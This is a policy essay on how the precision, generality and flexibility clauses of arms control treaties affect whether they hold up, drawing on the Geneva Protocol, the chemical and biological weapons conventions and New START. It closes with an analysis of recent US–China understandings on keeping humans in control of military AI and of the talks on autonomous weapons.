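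The gap in the treaty probably did more to cause this race than the number did. Navies that could not build battleships were always likely to spend the money on the next largest ship, and the American and Japanese navies both wanted big cruisers for the long distances of the Pacific. But because of the number, every navy knew which ship its rivals would build. Schelling saw that a conspicuous number can help enemies stop at the same point, but here it helped them all start building at the same size. A promise not to build "excessively large" cruisers would have set no common target, but each of the five navies would have had to decide for itself what was excessive.

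The Treaty of Versailles had a similar effect after the First World War. It severely limited Germany's conventional weapons, and *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) notes that this encouraged Germany to invest in rockets, which the drafters had not thought to restrict.

### Two ways for wording to be open

The political scientist Justin Canfil's main argument is that removing ambiguity from a treaty can make it harder to apply to new technology. Some old agreements still govern inventions their drafters never imagined, without amendment or a court to broaden their meaning, even though many people assume that law always lags behind invention (often called the pacing problem). Canfil thinks whether an agreement lasts in this way depends on how its wording is imprecise.

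Linguists distinguish vagueness from generality, which political scientists tend to conflate. A vague word has no exact boundary. For example, nobody can say at what weight a missile becomes "heavy". A general word names a wide category, as "weapon" does compared with "rifle". A word can be vague, general, both or neither. According to Canfil, vagueness gives an agreement divergent flexibility, because each state can plausibly defend the reading it prefers. Generality gives it convergent flexibility, because states tend to interpret the open wording the same way when a new case arises.

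The idea comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. A word for a category is a hypernym of the words for things in it, so "vehicle" is a hypernym of "car". People decide whether something belongs to a category by asking whether it is a type of that category, such as whether a car is a type of vehicle. The answers chain together, so if a taxi is a car and a car is a vehicle, a taxi is a vehicle. The more features something new shares with familiar members of a category, the more readily people add it to the category.

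Canfil illustrates this with a rule the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous, which bans vehicles from a park. If the park's managers had instead banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the rule would have been clear and would have allowed baby carriages. But when the automobile was invented a year later, drivers could have argued that the ban didn't cover cars because no horse pulled them. If the rule had banned "vehicles", hardly anyone would have argued that cars were exempt.

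Under international law's Lotus principle, named after a 1927 judgment, states may do whatever the law does not forbid. Every new device is therefore either forbidden or permitted, and a broader prohibition leaves fewer devices permitted. A state that wants a new device must persuade others that it is not forbidden, even though most of them already consider it so.

### The satellite experiment

Canfil tested the theory in a randomized trial with 450 people trained in law, as part of a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. Canfil recruited them through national security law societies at five American law schools. A third were not American, and 41 percent had some experience practicing law. They were told to spend thirty minutes on a legal brief, but the median entrant spent more than two hours.

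The scenario was set in 2039. Under an invented Orbital Convention, each country could have 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. The convention had no procedure for settling disputes or for withdrawing. Entrants had to advise whether a new satellite called XNS was restricted, which would put its owner over the limit. Canfil varied three things at random, making eight versions:

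- XNS either followed a regular orbit much like those of earlier satellites, or followed a path that never quite repeated, around the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- The convention defined restricted satellites either in specific terms, such as an orbit around a "planetary barycenter" (a center of mass tied to a planet), or in looser terms, such as a "gravitational centerpoint".
- The client was either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented XNS and considered it a top national priority.

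Each entrant classified the satellite and rated their confidence, and Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point scale from permitted to restricted. With the specific text, entrants readily classified the ordinary satellite as restricted but were reluctant to classify the novel one that way. With the looser text, they tended to classify both as restricted.

Canfil gives estimates of 1.66 for the specific text with the ordinary satellite and −4.84 for the specific text with the novel one. The second figure is too large to be an average on a seven-point scale centered on zero, so it is presumably the regression's interaction term. If so, specific wording had large effects compared with the looser wording, moving opinions of the ordinary satellite about 1.7 points toward restriction and opinions of the novel one about 3.2 points toward permission.

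Working for the government that wanted XNS moved the average by −0.27, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it did affect how entrants argued. Canfil statistically analyzed the topics in the briefs and found that, among entrants who recommended restraint, advisers to the neutral office relied more on the plain meaning of the text. Advisers to the government wrote more about credibility and legitimacy, and warned their client how other states would react.

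The trial better supports the claim that general wording preserves agreement than the claim that vague wording makes opinions diverge. Four provisions differed between the texts, and in the looser text two of them were general and two were vague. Canfil mixed them on purpose, reasoning that if vagueness makes opinions diverge, any agreement must be due to generality. But no group received a text that was only vague, so the trial cannot show that vagueness causes divergence. The dispute over "heavy" missiles is better evidence of that.

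The failure of the specific text is also less surprising than the success of the looser one. Good lawyers could be expected to notice that a definition tied to planets leaves out an orbit that is not around a planet. Averages also don't show how far people agreed. If only two-thirds of the entrants favored restriction, the average would lean toward restriction, but a government looking for a respectable argument on the other side could still find one.

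A more basic problem is that Canfil treats generality as a kind of imprecision. Abbott and colleagues define precision by how much room the wording leaves for reasonable disagreement. If almost everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle, then "no vehicles" is both broad and precise about cars. The specific texts in Canfil's examples fail because they are narrow. Much of the evidence therefore fits the older view that rivals do best with terms they will both read the same way. Schelling recommended "no gas" for its clarity, and it is about as general as a rule on gas can be.

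### Tear gas and nerve agents

Canfil also compares two real treaties. The Geneva Protocol bans the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of analogous liquids, materials and devices. It does not mention tear gas, which police forces were already using. In March 1965, newspapers reported that American and South Vietnamese forces had used new, much stronger kinds of tear gas in combat. One of them, DM, was known to kill at least 1 to 2 percent of the people exposed to it.

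American officials answered that tear gas was more humane than bullets. Allies still complained, and President Johnson barred the army from using it without his approval. The United States had never ratified the protocol. Richard Nixon wanted to ratify it before talks began on a new chemical weapons treaty, and ordered a review of whether tear gas could be exempt. The review concluded in August 1969 that opinion probably favored the restrictive reading. Only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American one. White House officials feared that insisting on it would "brand" Americans as lawbreakers. In 1975 President Ford renounced the use of tear gas in war, with some exceptions, and the United States ratified the protocol.

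Canfil considers this a success for general wording. A short, forty-year-old text constrained a superpower that had not joined the agreement, despite objections from the superpower's military.

However, the governments involved agreed less than this suggests. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared by 80 votes to 3 that the protocol covered all chemical agents of war, but 36 states abstained. Britain said in 1930 that the protocol covered tear gas, but announced in 1970 that it did not cover CS, the main type in dispute. Ford's order ruled out only the first use of tear gas in war and kept exceptions for saving lives, such as rescuing downed aircrew. The general wording made the permissive reading politically damaging enough to change American policy, but Ford's administration still maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas.

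The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, includes lists of chemicals identified by their structure. The Soviet Union had secretly developed novichok, a family of nerve agents that was not on the lists, partly to get around the convention. American officials had known of the possibility since 1990, but did not raise it in the negotiations for fear of exposing their sources. In March 2018 somebody in Salisbury, England, used novichok on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, who survived. According to Canfil, other states could not find Russia in breach because the convention did not list the chemical, so they had to start amending the lists.

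The amendment took more than two years. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of chemicals, which would have covered at least 300 billion possible structures, many of them not very toxic. Russia's version covered seven structures from the same families. Two months after the new lists took effect in June 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the lists still did not cover.

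But the convention also covers unlisted chemicals. Its second article defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry. That definition covered the chemical used to try to kill a man in Salisbury, and Britain accused Russia of breaking the convention within weeks of the attack. Russia denied responsibility. The lists mainly determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection.

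Canfil suggests that a general ban on nerve agents suitable for weapons would have deprived Russia of its excuse, but the convention already contained a broader ban. The novichok case is therefore poor evidence that specific treaties fail, though it does show the burden of updating a list. It also suggests that a treaty can sensibly use a general definition to cover unforeseen agents and an exact list so that inspectors know what to look for.

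### Can drafters tell which kind they are writing?

"Heavy", "significant" and "drastic" describe points on a scale, so a drafter who uses one without a number can expect each side to choose the point that suits it. A noun that names a kind of thing, such as "nuclear weapon", is safer.

Hart's park example, which he used to make nearly the opposite point to Canfil's, shows why this is not a complete guide. Hart took it as obvious that a car was a vehicle, and asked whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars were too. People therefore agree about whether "vehicle" covers a car but disagree about a skateboard. Whether they agree depends on both the word and the new case, and drafters know only the word. Canfil acknowledges that people with very different experience may disagree about the edges of a category, but expects them to disagree less as the category gets wider.

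The ABM Treaty is a hard case for Canfil's theory. It defines an ABM system by its purpose, which is the kind of general wording Canfil recommends, and the definition easily covers a space laser built to shoot down missiles. The Reagan administration still argued otherwise, relying on the more specific wording around the definition. Canfil mentions in a footnote that American lasers became controversial under the treaty, but does not test the theory against the dispute. A drafter might conclude that a list placed beside a general term should come with a plain statement that the list does not limit the term.

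Governments could also test a draft before signing it, using a method based on Canfil's trial. They would describe several technologies that do not yet exist, give the draft to lawyers from both sides, tell half of them that their client badly wants the technology, and see whether this changes their answers. The test would catch some bad wording, but it would miss problems with technologies that nobody thought to include, which are the ones most likely to cause trouble.

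### When a rival gains from disagreeing

Canfil's main evidence that general wording holds up under political pressure is that the client had only a small effect in the trial. But the entrants were competing for prizes that rewarded clear and persuasive writing, and they knew a law professor would help apply the rules. A government lawyer faces a different kind of pressure when the minister has already ordered the satellite. All the entrants had also trained at least partly in American law schools. Canfil found no differences by nationality or legal tradition, but rivals may have less in common than 450 people who joined the same kind of student society.

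Canfil grants that some governments let their lawyers shape policy, some ask them to justify a decision already made, and some forget to consult them.

A government that wants a permissive reading may still hold back from acting on it, as the United States did over both the ABM Treaty and tear gas. It could defend such a reading in both cases, but it needed something, such as money from Congress or influence over the next treaty, from people who did not accept that reading. General wording seems to work by making the self-serving reading embarrassing, so it should work less well on a government that needs nothing from such people or has stopped caring what they think. Canfil allows that some technologies may be so valuable that a state will accept the embarrassment.

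Rivals also have to agree to general wording. A state that expects to lead in a technology has good reason to insist on specific terms, because the treaty then won't cover its new inventions and its rivals will have to bargain for every extension. But states can misjudge who will be ahead, as Canfil points out. Rivals are most likely to accept a general ban when none of them is confident of inventing the next weapon first.

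## Can a precise agreement still bend?

Broad wording can make an agreement cover things its drafters did not foresee, but negotiators can also keep the duties exact and add provisions that allow flexibility. New START, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set a cap of 1,550 warheads but let each side choose its own mix of missiles and bombers and replace old weapons with new ones. The treaty also had a time limit, a withdrawal right, an amendment procedure and a joint commission.

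Most agreements have at least one flexibility device. For *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. In the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 70 percent have a withdrawal clause and 19 percent an escape clause. Only 13 agreements have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

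Scholars disagree about whether one device can replace another. Helfer quotes Richard Bilder's view that easy withdrawal or a short duration leaves less need for other protections. Koremenos argues in the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, that each device solves a different problem. Koremenos is probably closer to the truth for rivals, because a government that wants to keep an arms treaty but change one definition gains little from a right to leave.

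### Time limits

New START was to last ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five. They extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. A time limit depends only on the date, so neither side has to accuse the other of anything or prove that circumstances have changed.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos argues that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are less certain how it will turn out and more averse to risk, and less likely to do so when renegotiating is costly. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two states gain 10 a year from an agreement and split it equally. Some years later, a change in technology will shift the division by *x*, and either state is equally likely to be the winner. Under a permanent agreement, each will then get 5 + *x* or 5 − *x*. Under a limited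 one, they can renegotiate and return to 5 each, at a cost equivalent to *k* a year. If a state values a gamble at its average minus half its variance times *ρ*, a measure of risk aversion, it prefers the time limit when

½*ρx*² > *k*.

With *ρ* = 0.25 and *k* = 1, a possible shift of 2 is too small to justify renegotiating, because the left side is 0.5. A possible shift of 4 raises the left side to 2, so both states want the time limit. The eventual winner would rather keep its larger share, but without a new deal the agreement ends and the winner gets nothing. Under a permanent agreement, the winner could refuse to amend.

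Koremenos tested the three predictions on a random sample of treaties and found strong support for them. The main difficulty is measuring uncertainty, since nobody can observe how unsure negotiators were decades ago. One group of researchers inferred it from each agreement's subject and the history between its parties. A separate group recorded the clauses, so that the clauses would not influence the first group's judgment. The sample also leaves out agreements that states failed to reach, and few of the treaties in it are between military rivals.

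The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the argument fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent. Many states without nuclear weapons did not, because they were giving up the option to build them without knowing what the world would look like in a generation. They compromised on a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to continue. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

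A state that expects to do better without an agreement can abuse a time limit by letting the agreement run out, which requires no breach and no explanation. It can also delay consenting to an extension until the last moment to win concessions on something else. Even when both sides want to continue, they may miss the deadline. The START treaty of 1991 expired in December 2009, and the United States and Russia had no inspections for more than a year until New START took effect. New START ended with no replacement. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides observe the central limits for another year, and the United States did not respond.

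### Withdrawal for "supreme interests"

New START's version of the usual arms control withdrawal clause required three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. Even this is more than most treaties require. Helfer notes that states usually withdraw with a short letter that gives no reason.

The notice period protects the other side more than the statement does. In the repeated game described earlier, a state that cheats secretly gets 5 in that round because its rival is still complying. If it announces its departure and the rival has time to respond, both states arm and the departing state gets only 1. Notice removes the gain from surprise as long as the departing state keeps complying until the period ends and the rival can arm by then. Helfer cites a study in which Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in agreements that states were tempted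 to break.

The United States used the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause in December 2001, giving six months' notice that it would leave. Its departure also ended the long dispute over lasers in space. The Soviet Union had said that an American withdrawal would be grounds for leaving START, but Russia stayed in START and negotiated another arms treaty with the United States in 2002.

North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was less orderly. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period. A state can also develop civilian nuclear technology while it is a member and then leave to make weapons, and a longer notice period would do little to prevent this.

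Withdrawals are uncommon but not exceptional. Among 5,416 multilateral agreements, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. They were concentrated in 191 of the agreements, and no state left any of the others in that period.

In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension. Russia in effect exempted itself from the treaty's data exchanges, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

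### Escape clauses

The best-known escape clause comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade before the World Trade Organization. A member could raise a tariff it had promised to keep low if an unforeseen surge of imports caused "serious injury" to its producers. Members used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994.

A government under pressure from a struggling industry can easily exaggerate the injury from imports. The GATT's drafters discouraged this by requiring a country that used the escape clause to compensate its trading partners or accept retaliation. According to research that Helfer reviews, compensation and retaliation became rare, and members came to rely instead on the right to challenge a doubtful claim of injury before trade judges. The United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, lost the case the next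 year and removed them.

Helfer concludes that the emergency clauses in human rights treaties "appear to matter least where they are needed most." Studies covering 1976 to 2007 found that stable democracies whose courts and voters could hold the government to account were the most likely to use the clauses. Another study found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies, including some rights that the treaties never allow a state to suspend.

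Rivals have no judges like those who settle trade disputes, and few would accept compensation for a rival's new missile. But the naval powers of the 1930s wrote an escape clause that needed neither judges nor compensation. In the second London Naval Treaty, signed in March 1936, the United States, Britain and France limited battleship guns to 14 inches. If Japan or Italy had not accepted this limit by April 1, 1937, it would rise to 16 inches for everyone. Japan refused, and the limit rose. In 1938 the three powers used a similar provision, known as an escalator clause, to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

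The caliber clause was hard to abuse because its trigger was as easy to verify as the limit itself. Everybody could see whether Japan had signed, and no party gained an advantage over the others when the limit rose. The clause could not make Japan stop building, but it let the remaining parties respond to Japan without accusing each other of a breach. A trigger such as "serious injury" leaves far more to the judgment of the state that claims it.

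### Technical annexes and consultative commissions

Governments often put principles in the main text of a treaty and details in an annex that is easier to change. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* describes New START as a main text and a protocol with ten parts and three annexes. The United States and Russia had to ratify any amendment to the main text, which in the United States takes two-thirds of the Senate. They could change the protocol by agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of delegates from each side, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. They could therefore revise an inspection procedure without reopening the debate over the limit of 1,550 warheads.

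Governments could exploit the word "substantive." One might present a real concession as a technical correction to avoid a vote in its legislature, and a rival might block a harmless correction by calling it substantive. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar fast route for changing its annexes. A change that the treaty's executive council recommends takes effect unless at least one member objects within 90 days, in which case it goes to the full conference of members.

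New START also left some numbers for the two sides to settle later. They agreed to exchange telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight) from at most five launches a year, but the treaty did not set the exact amount. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) lists an agreement in the commission on how much each side would provide.

If one party believed that the other was developing a new kind of strategic arm, it could also raise the question in the commission. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which was a ballistic missile or a bomber. The United States had a right to discuss these weapons, but Russia did not have to accept limits on them.

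A commission that decides by agreement works only as long as both sides want it to. Either side can refuse every proposal, prolong the discussion while it finishes building the weapon in question, or stay away from meetings. In November 2022, Russia postponed a meeting of the New START commission shortly before it was due to begin. The commission had not met again when Russia suspended the treaty three months later.

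### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Negotiators who cannot yet agree on details sometimes sign a general convention first and add detailed protocols later. The parties to the Vienna Convention of March 1985 promised to share research and to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the ozone layer, but they did not limit any gas. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

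The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Industrialized countries agreed to freeze their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Some CFCs destroy more ozone than others, so the drafters multiplied the tonnage of each gas by a number for its destructive power and added up the results. Each country could then decide which gases to cut first.

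The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for change. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. The parties agreed in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialized countries moved their deadline to 1996.

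The general convention gave governments a forum and a habit of sharing data while the science was still unsettled. But a state can join a general agreement for the credit and then reject the specific commitments that follow. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets.

The waiting period is more dangerous for rivals. A country that cut its CFCs early did not become less secure if its neighbor delayed. The superpowers followed a fairly similar sequence with "heavy" missiles, and the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19 before they had agreed on what "heavy" meant. Cheating on the ozone rules is also unusually easy to detect from outside. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later studies traced much of it to eastern China.

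### Where states leave the duty itself vague

Governments regularly choose vague duties in some fields. Koremenos's chapter *(Im)precision and reservations* (2016) reports that only 2 percent of economic agreements are very or somewhat vague, compared with almost 40 percent of human rights agreements. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (2012), Koremenos and Hong give figures for all four subjects. The last column of the table shows how often agreements had the combination of problems that they say causes vague wording.

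| Subject | Agreements | Very or somewhat vague | Very precise | Distribution problem without coordination problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 2% | 36% | 0% |
| Security | 47 | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| Environment | 43 | 30% | 21% | 14% |
| Human rights | 41 | 39% | 15% | 51% |

The precision ratings are human judgments. In an earlier working paper, *The Continent of International Law* (2009), Koremenos cites a tax treaty between Italy and Australia as a very precise agreement because it defines each tax and sets criteria for residency. She rates the Genocide Convention very vague, partly because it leaves unclear whether states must intervene to prevent genocide. Two people coded each agreement, and a third then checked the precision ratings across the whole sample.

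Koremenos and Hong explain the pattern with two kinds of problem. States have a distribution problem when they could cooperate in several ways and strongly disagree about which is best. They have a coordination problem when they must settle on exactly one outcome or be worse off than with no agreement. If a treaty bans child labor without defining a child, one country might protect everyone under 18 while another stops at 15. The first would like the second to do more, but it still prefers this treaty to none. But if two superpowers promise only to "reduce ballistic weapons," and one scraps 600 missiles while the other scraps ten, the first is less safe than it would have been without the treaty.

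Vague wording can settle a distribution problem when there is no coordination problem, because each state can keep its own version of the norm. When the Organization of American States drafted its human rights convention, 12 of its 23 members allowed abortion in some cases. The drafters protected life "in general, from the moment of conception," and the words "in general" let every government defend the text at home. Koremenos and Hong report that once they account for such problems and the number of states involved, human rights agreements are essentially no vaguer than others.

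The environmental figures fit less well, since those agreements are vague about twice as often as they have the problem that is supposed to explain the vagueness. The security figures show that states write very precise security agreements as often as very precise economic ones, but roughly nine of the 47 security agreements are vague, and some of the 47 are between friendly states. The argument about superpowers rests on examples such as New START, not on a separate comparison of rivals with allies. It is still persuasive because it explains why the same government might accept loose terms on human rights but insist on exact ones for missiles.

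### Letting a court fill in the standard

States can also write a vague duty and have someone else interpret it, as they did in the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community. Its competition article banned companies from making agreements that distort competition, and listed five examples. The European Commission applied the article, and the European Court of Justice made the final decision on what it meant.

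The court soon had to decide whether the ban covered agreements between a manufacturer and a distributor. The German manufacturer Grundig had given a French company, Consten, the sole right to sell its electronics in France and had helped it keep out cheaper imports of the same products. The two companies argued that the ban did not cover their deal because they did not compete with each other, and Germany and Italy supported them. In 1966 the court ruled that the ban could apply to such agreements, and both governments had to accept an interpretation they had opposed.

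A court can supply what the drafters left out, so third-party delegation and precision should be partial substitutes. Koremenos and Hong cite an earlier study by Koremenos in which vaguer agreements were significantly more likely to send disputes to an international body. The evidence in the 2009 working paper is more mixed. In that paper, Koremenos measured how completely 142 agreements spelled out the parties' duties, using an index that combined precision with features such as length, annexes and the complexity of the problem. Completeness had almost no correlation with delegation to arbitrators or courts (−0.03) when she added these features together, but the correlation was −0.45 when she used a statistical method to extract what they had in common. Because the result depends so much on how the index is built, it only modestly supports the idea that delegation and precision are partial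 substitutes.

Rival states seldom let a court decide security disputes. The Soviet Union never gave the International Court of Justice general jurisdiction over its disputes. Rivals may doubt that any judge is neutral, and a ruling against them could force them to give up a weapon they think they need. A judge also needs evidence, and the 9M729 dispute showed that governments are reluctant to produce test records or reveal intelligence. Finally, the loser may ignore the ruling. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaragua's harbors. The United States stopped taking part, withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985, lost the case in 1986 and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

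States are more willing to let outsiders establish facts than interpret a treaty. According to Koremenos, 63 percent of the disarmament agreements in the sample give an intergovernmental organization a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. An inspector who counts fuel rods in a reactor does not decide what the treaty means, so a government gives up less by admitting one.

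In a master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) associates longer-lived arms control agreements with outside bodies for settling disputes and with a lack of verification. But longevity is a poor measure of success, because states have little reason to leave a treaty they can break without getting caught.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a long-lived treaty of this kind. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine. This test covers germs that nobody has yet discovered or engineered, and it allows vaccine research. The convention has no list of agents, no permitted quantities and no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had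 a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The problem was that other governments could not find out what was in the laboratory. The wording was not at fault, since no reasonable reading of a peaceful purpose includes anthrax weapons.

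The purpose test is harder to apply to defensive research. A laboratory that grows a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine may look like one that grows it for a weapon, and the permitted quantity depends on what the scientists intend. Members negotiated over an inspection protocol from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would put biodefense and commercial secrets at risk.

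The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its own purpose test with the lists and inspections that the biological treaty lacks. The three lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Each member may hold at most one metric ton in total of the chemicals on the first list, which includes sarin and other nerve agents. Members must declare their relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 metric tons.

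Inspectors can use the lists to compare a plant's stock with its declaration without guessing the owner's intent. Chlorine is on none of the lists because industry uses enormous amounts of it. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the towns of Saraqib and Douma in 2018. Those attacks breached the convention under the purpose test, even though inspections of listed chemicals would not have flagged the possession of chlorine.

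Inspections of declared plants also have limits. Syria's declaration was incomplete, and members have never used their right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country. Apart from its drafting, the chemical treaty had the advantage of covering weapons that are easier to inspect for than biological ones. Stockpiles of nerve agent run to thousands of tons and take large plants to make, whereas a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one within days. Inspectors would therefore have found it much harder to enforce a schedule of microbes with permitted quantities.

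## What have states agreed about AI delegation, and how precise is it?

At a meeting in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The White House published the sentence in its account of the meeting, and the Chinese government published a matching one. Neither government signed anything or gave an outside body a role in interpreting the promise.

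The statement is clear about which weapons it covers, because "nuclear weapons" names a kind of object, but less clear about how people and machines may divide the work. Suppose software monitors the warning sensors, reports incoming enemy missiles and recommends a response, which a president has eight minutes to accept or reject. The president still makes the decision, so either government could call this human control.

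In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, which arguably covers the warning software too. About sixty governments endorsed similar wording in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Xi accepted the narrower phrase two months later, possibly only because it left out the warning systems.

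The promise was easy to make because American policy already required a human role in nuclear decisions, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let software launch its missiles.

### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed to a much wider limit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it in three ways, using "SI," for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred name for AI:

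- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes."
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The table applies the three versions to some invented acts. In each case, software acts without asking anybody first.

| Act | Any military decision? | Major military action? | Launch of a major military operation? |
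|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders spare engines for an air base | Yes | No | No |
| A drone finds and destroys one truck during an offensive that a general ordered | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Software chooses thousands of targets during the same offensive | Yes | Yes | No, because the general launched it |
| Software starts a large missile attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even where the answer is yes, the first and third versions require only that a human be "involved," and Bessent did not explain how much involvement is enough. The general who ordered the offensive was arguably involved in every strike that followed. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Neither navy is likely to give them up, so Bessent probably did not mean the first version to require a person to approve every shot.

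The word "major" raises the same difficulty as "heavy" did in SALT I. A government that plans many small autonomous strikes can regard each one as minor, while its rival regards them together as major.

Bessent cited no document, and neither government appears to have published one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, does not mention military decisions (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). It reports a general remark by Xi that the two countries should guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The only agreement it lists is a plan of action for "strategic stability" between the two countries. Xi had made a similar remark about human control at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol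 Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

No Chinese statement seems to confirm any of Bessent's three versions. Xi may still have accepted one of them in person. But if the United States later accused China of breaking the understanding, China could reply that it had agreed only to the general principle, and the United States would have no shared text to cite, unlike in 2024.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

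Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and China had agreed on a procedure for discussing AI. They would hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarizes these terms from the White House's announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

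China was slower to confirm the channel. When a reporter asked on September 24 whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline, a foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the reporter ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？*. On November 11, the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) quoted Bessent in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) as saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two governments were still setting up the channel.

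Neither arrangement limits what a government may hand over to AI. A state could let software choose all its targets and still comply fully if it attended the meetings and answered calls. Even the duty to warn is unclear because, as Berkowitz notes, nobody has explained which incidents would count. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches.

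A channel can still be useful even if it doesn't limit conduct. If a software fault sent a group of Chinese drones toward an American ship, a quick warning from China might stop the crew from treating the drones as an attack. In the repeated game described earlier, false alarms of this kind did more damage than undetected cheating. But a government planning a real attack could also blame a software fault, so a warning will help only if the other side has some reason to believe it.

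The two governments have not fully agreed on what to call the technology. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence." In 新华社's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. In November Xinhua used the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks and the term for "super intelligence" in Trump's. The difference is harmless while everybody knows what Trump means, but a later government could argue that an ordinary targeting program is not superintelligent and that no limit on "SI" applies to it.

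### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have written much more about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator intervening. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

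In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in CCW, 2025). Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) said on behalf of a larger group of states that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. On the last day of the experts' final session, in September 2026, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The experts still adopted their report by consensus.

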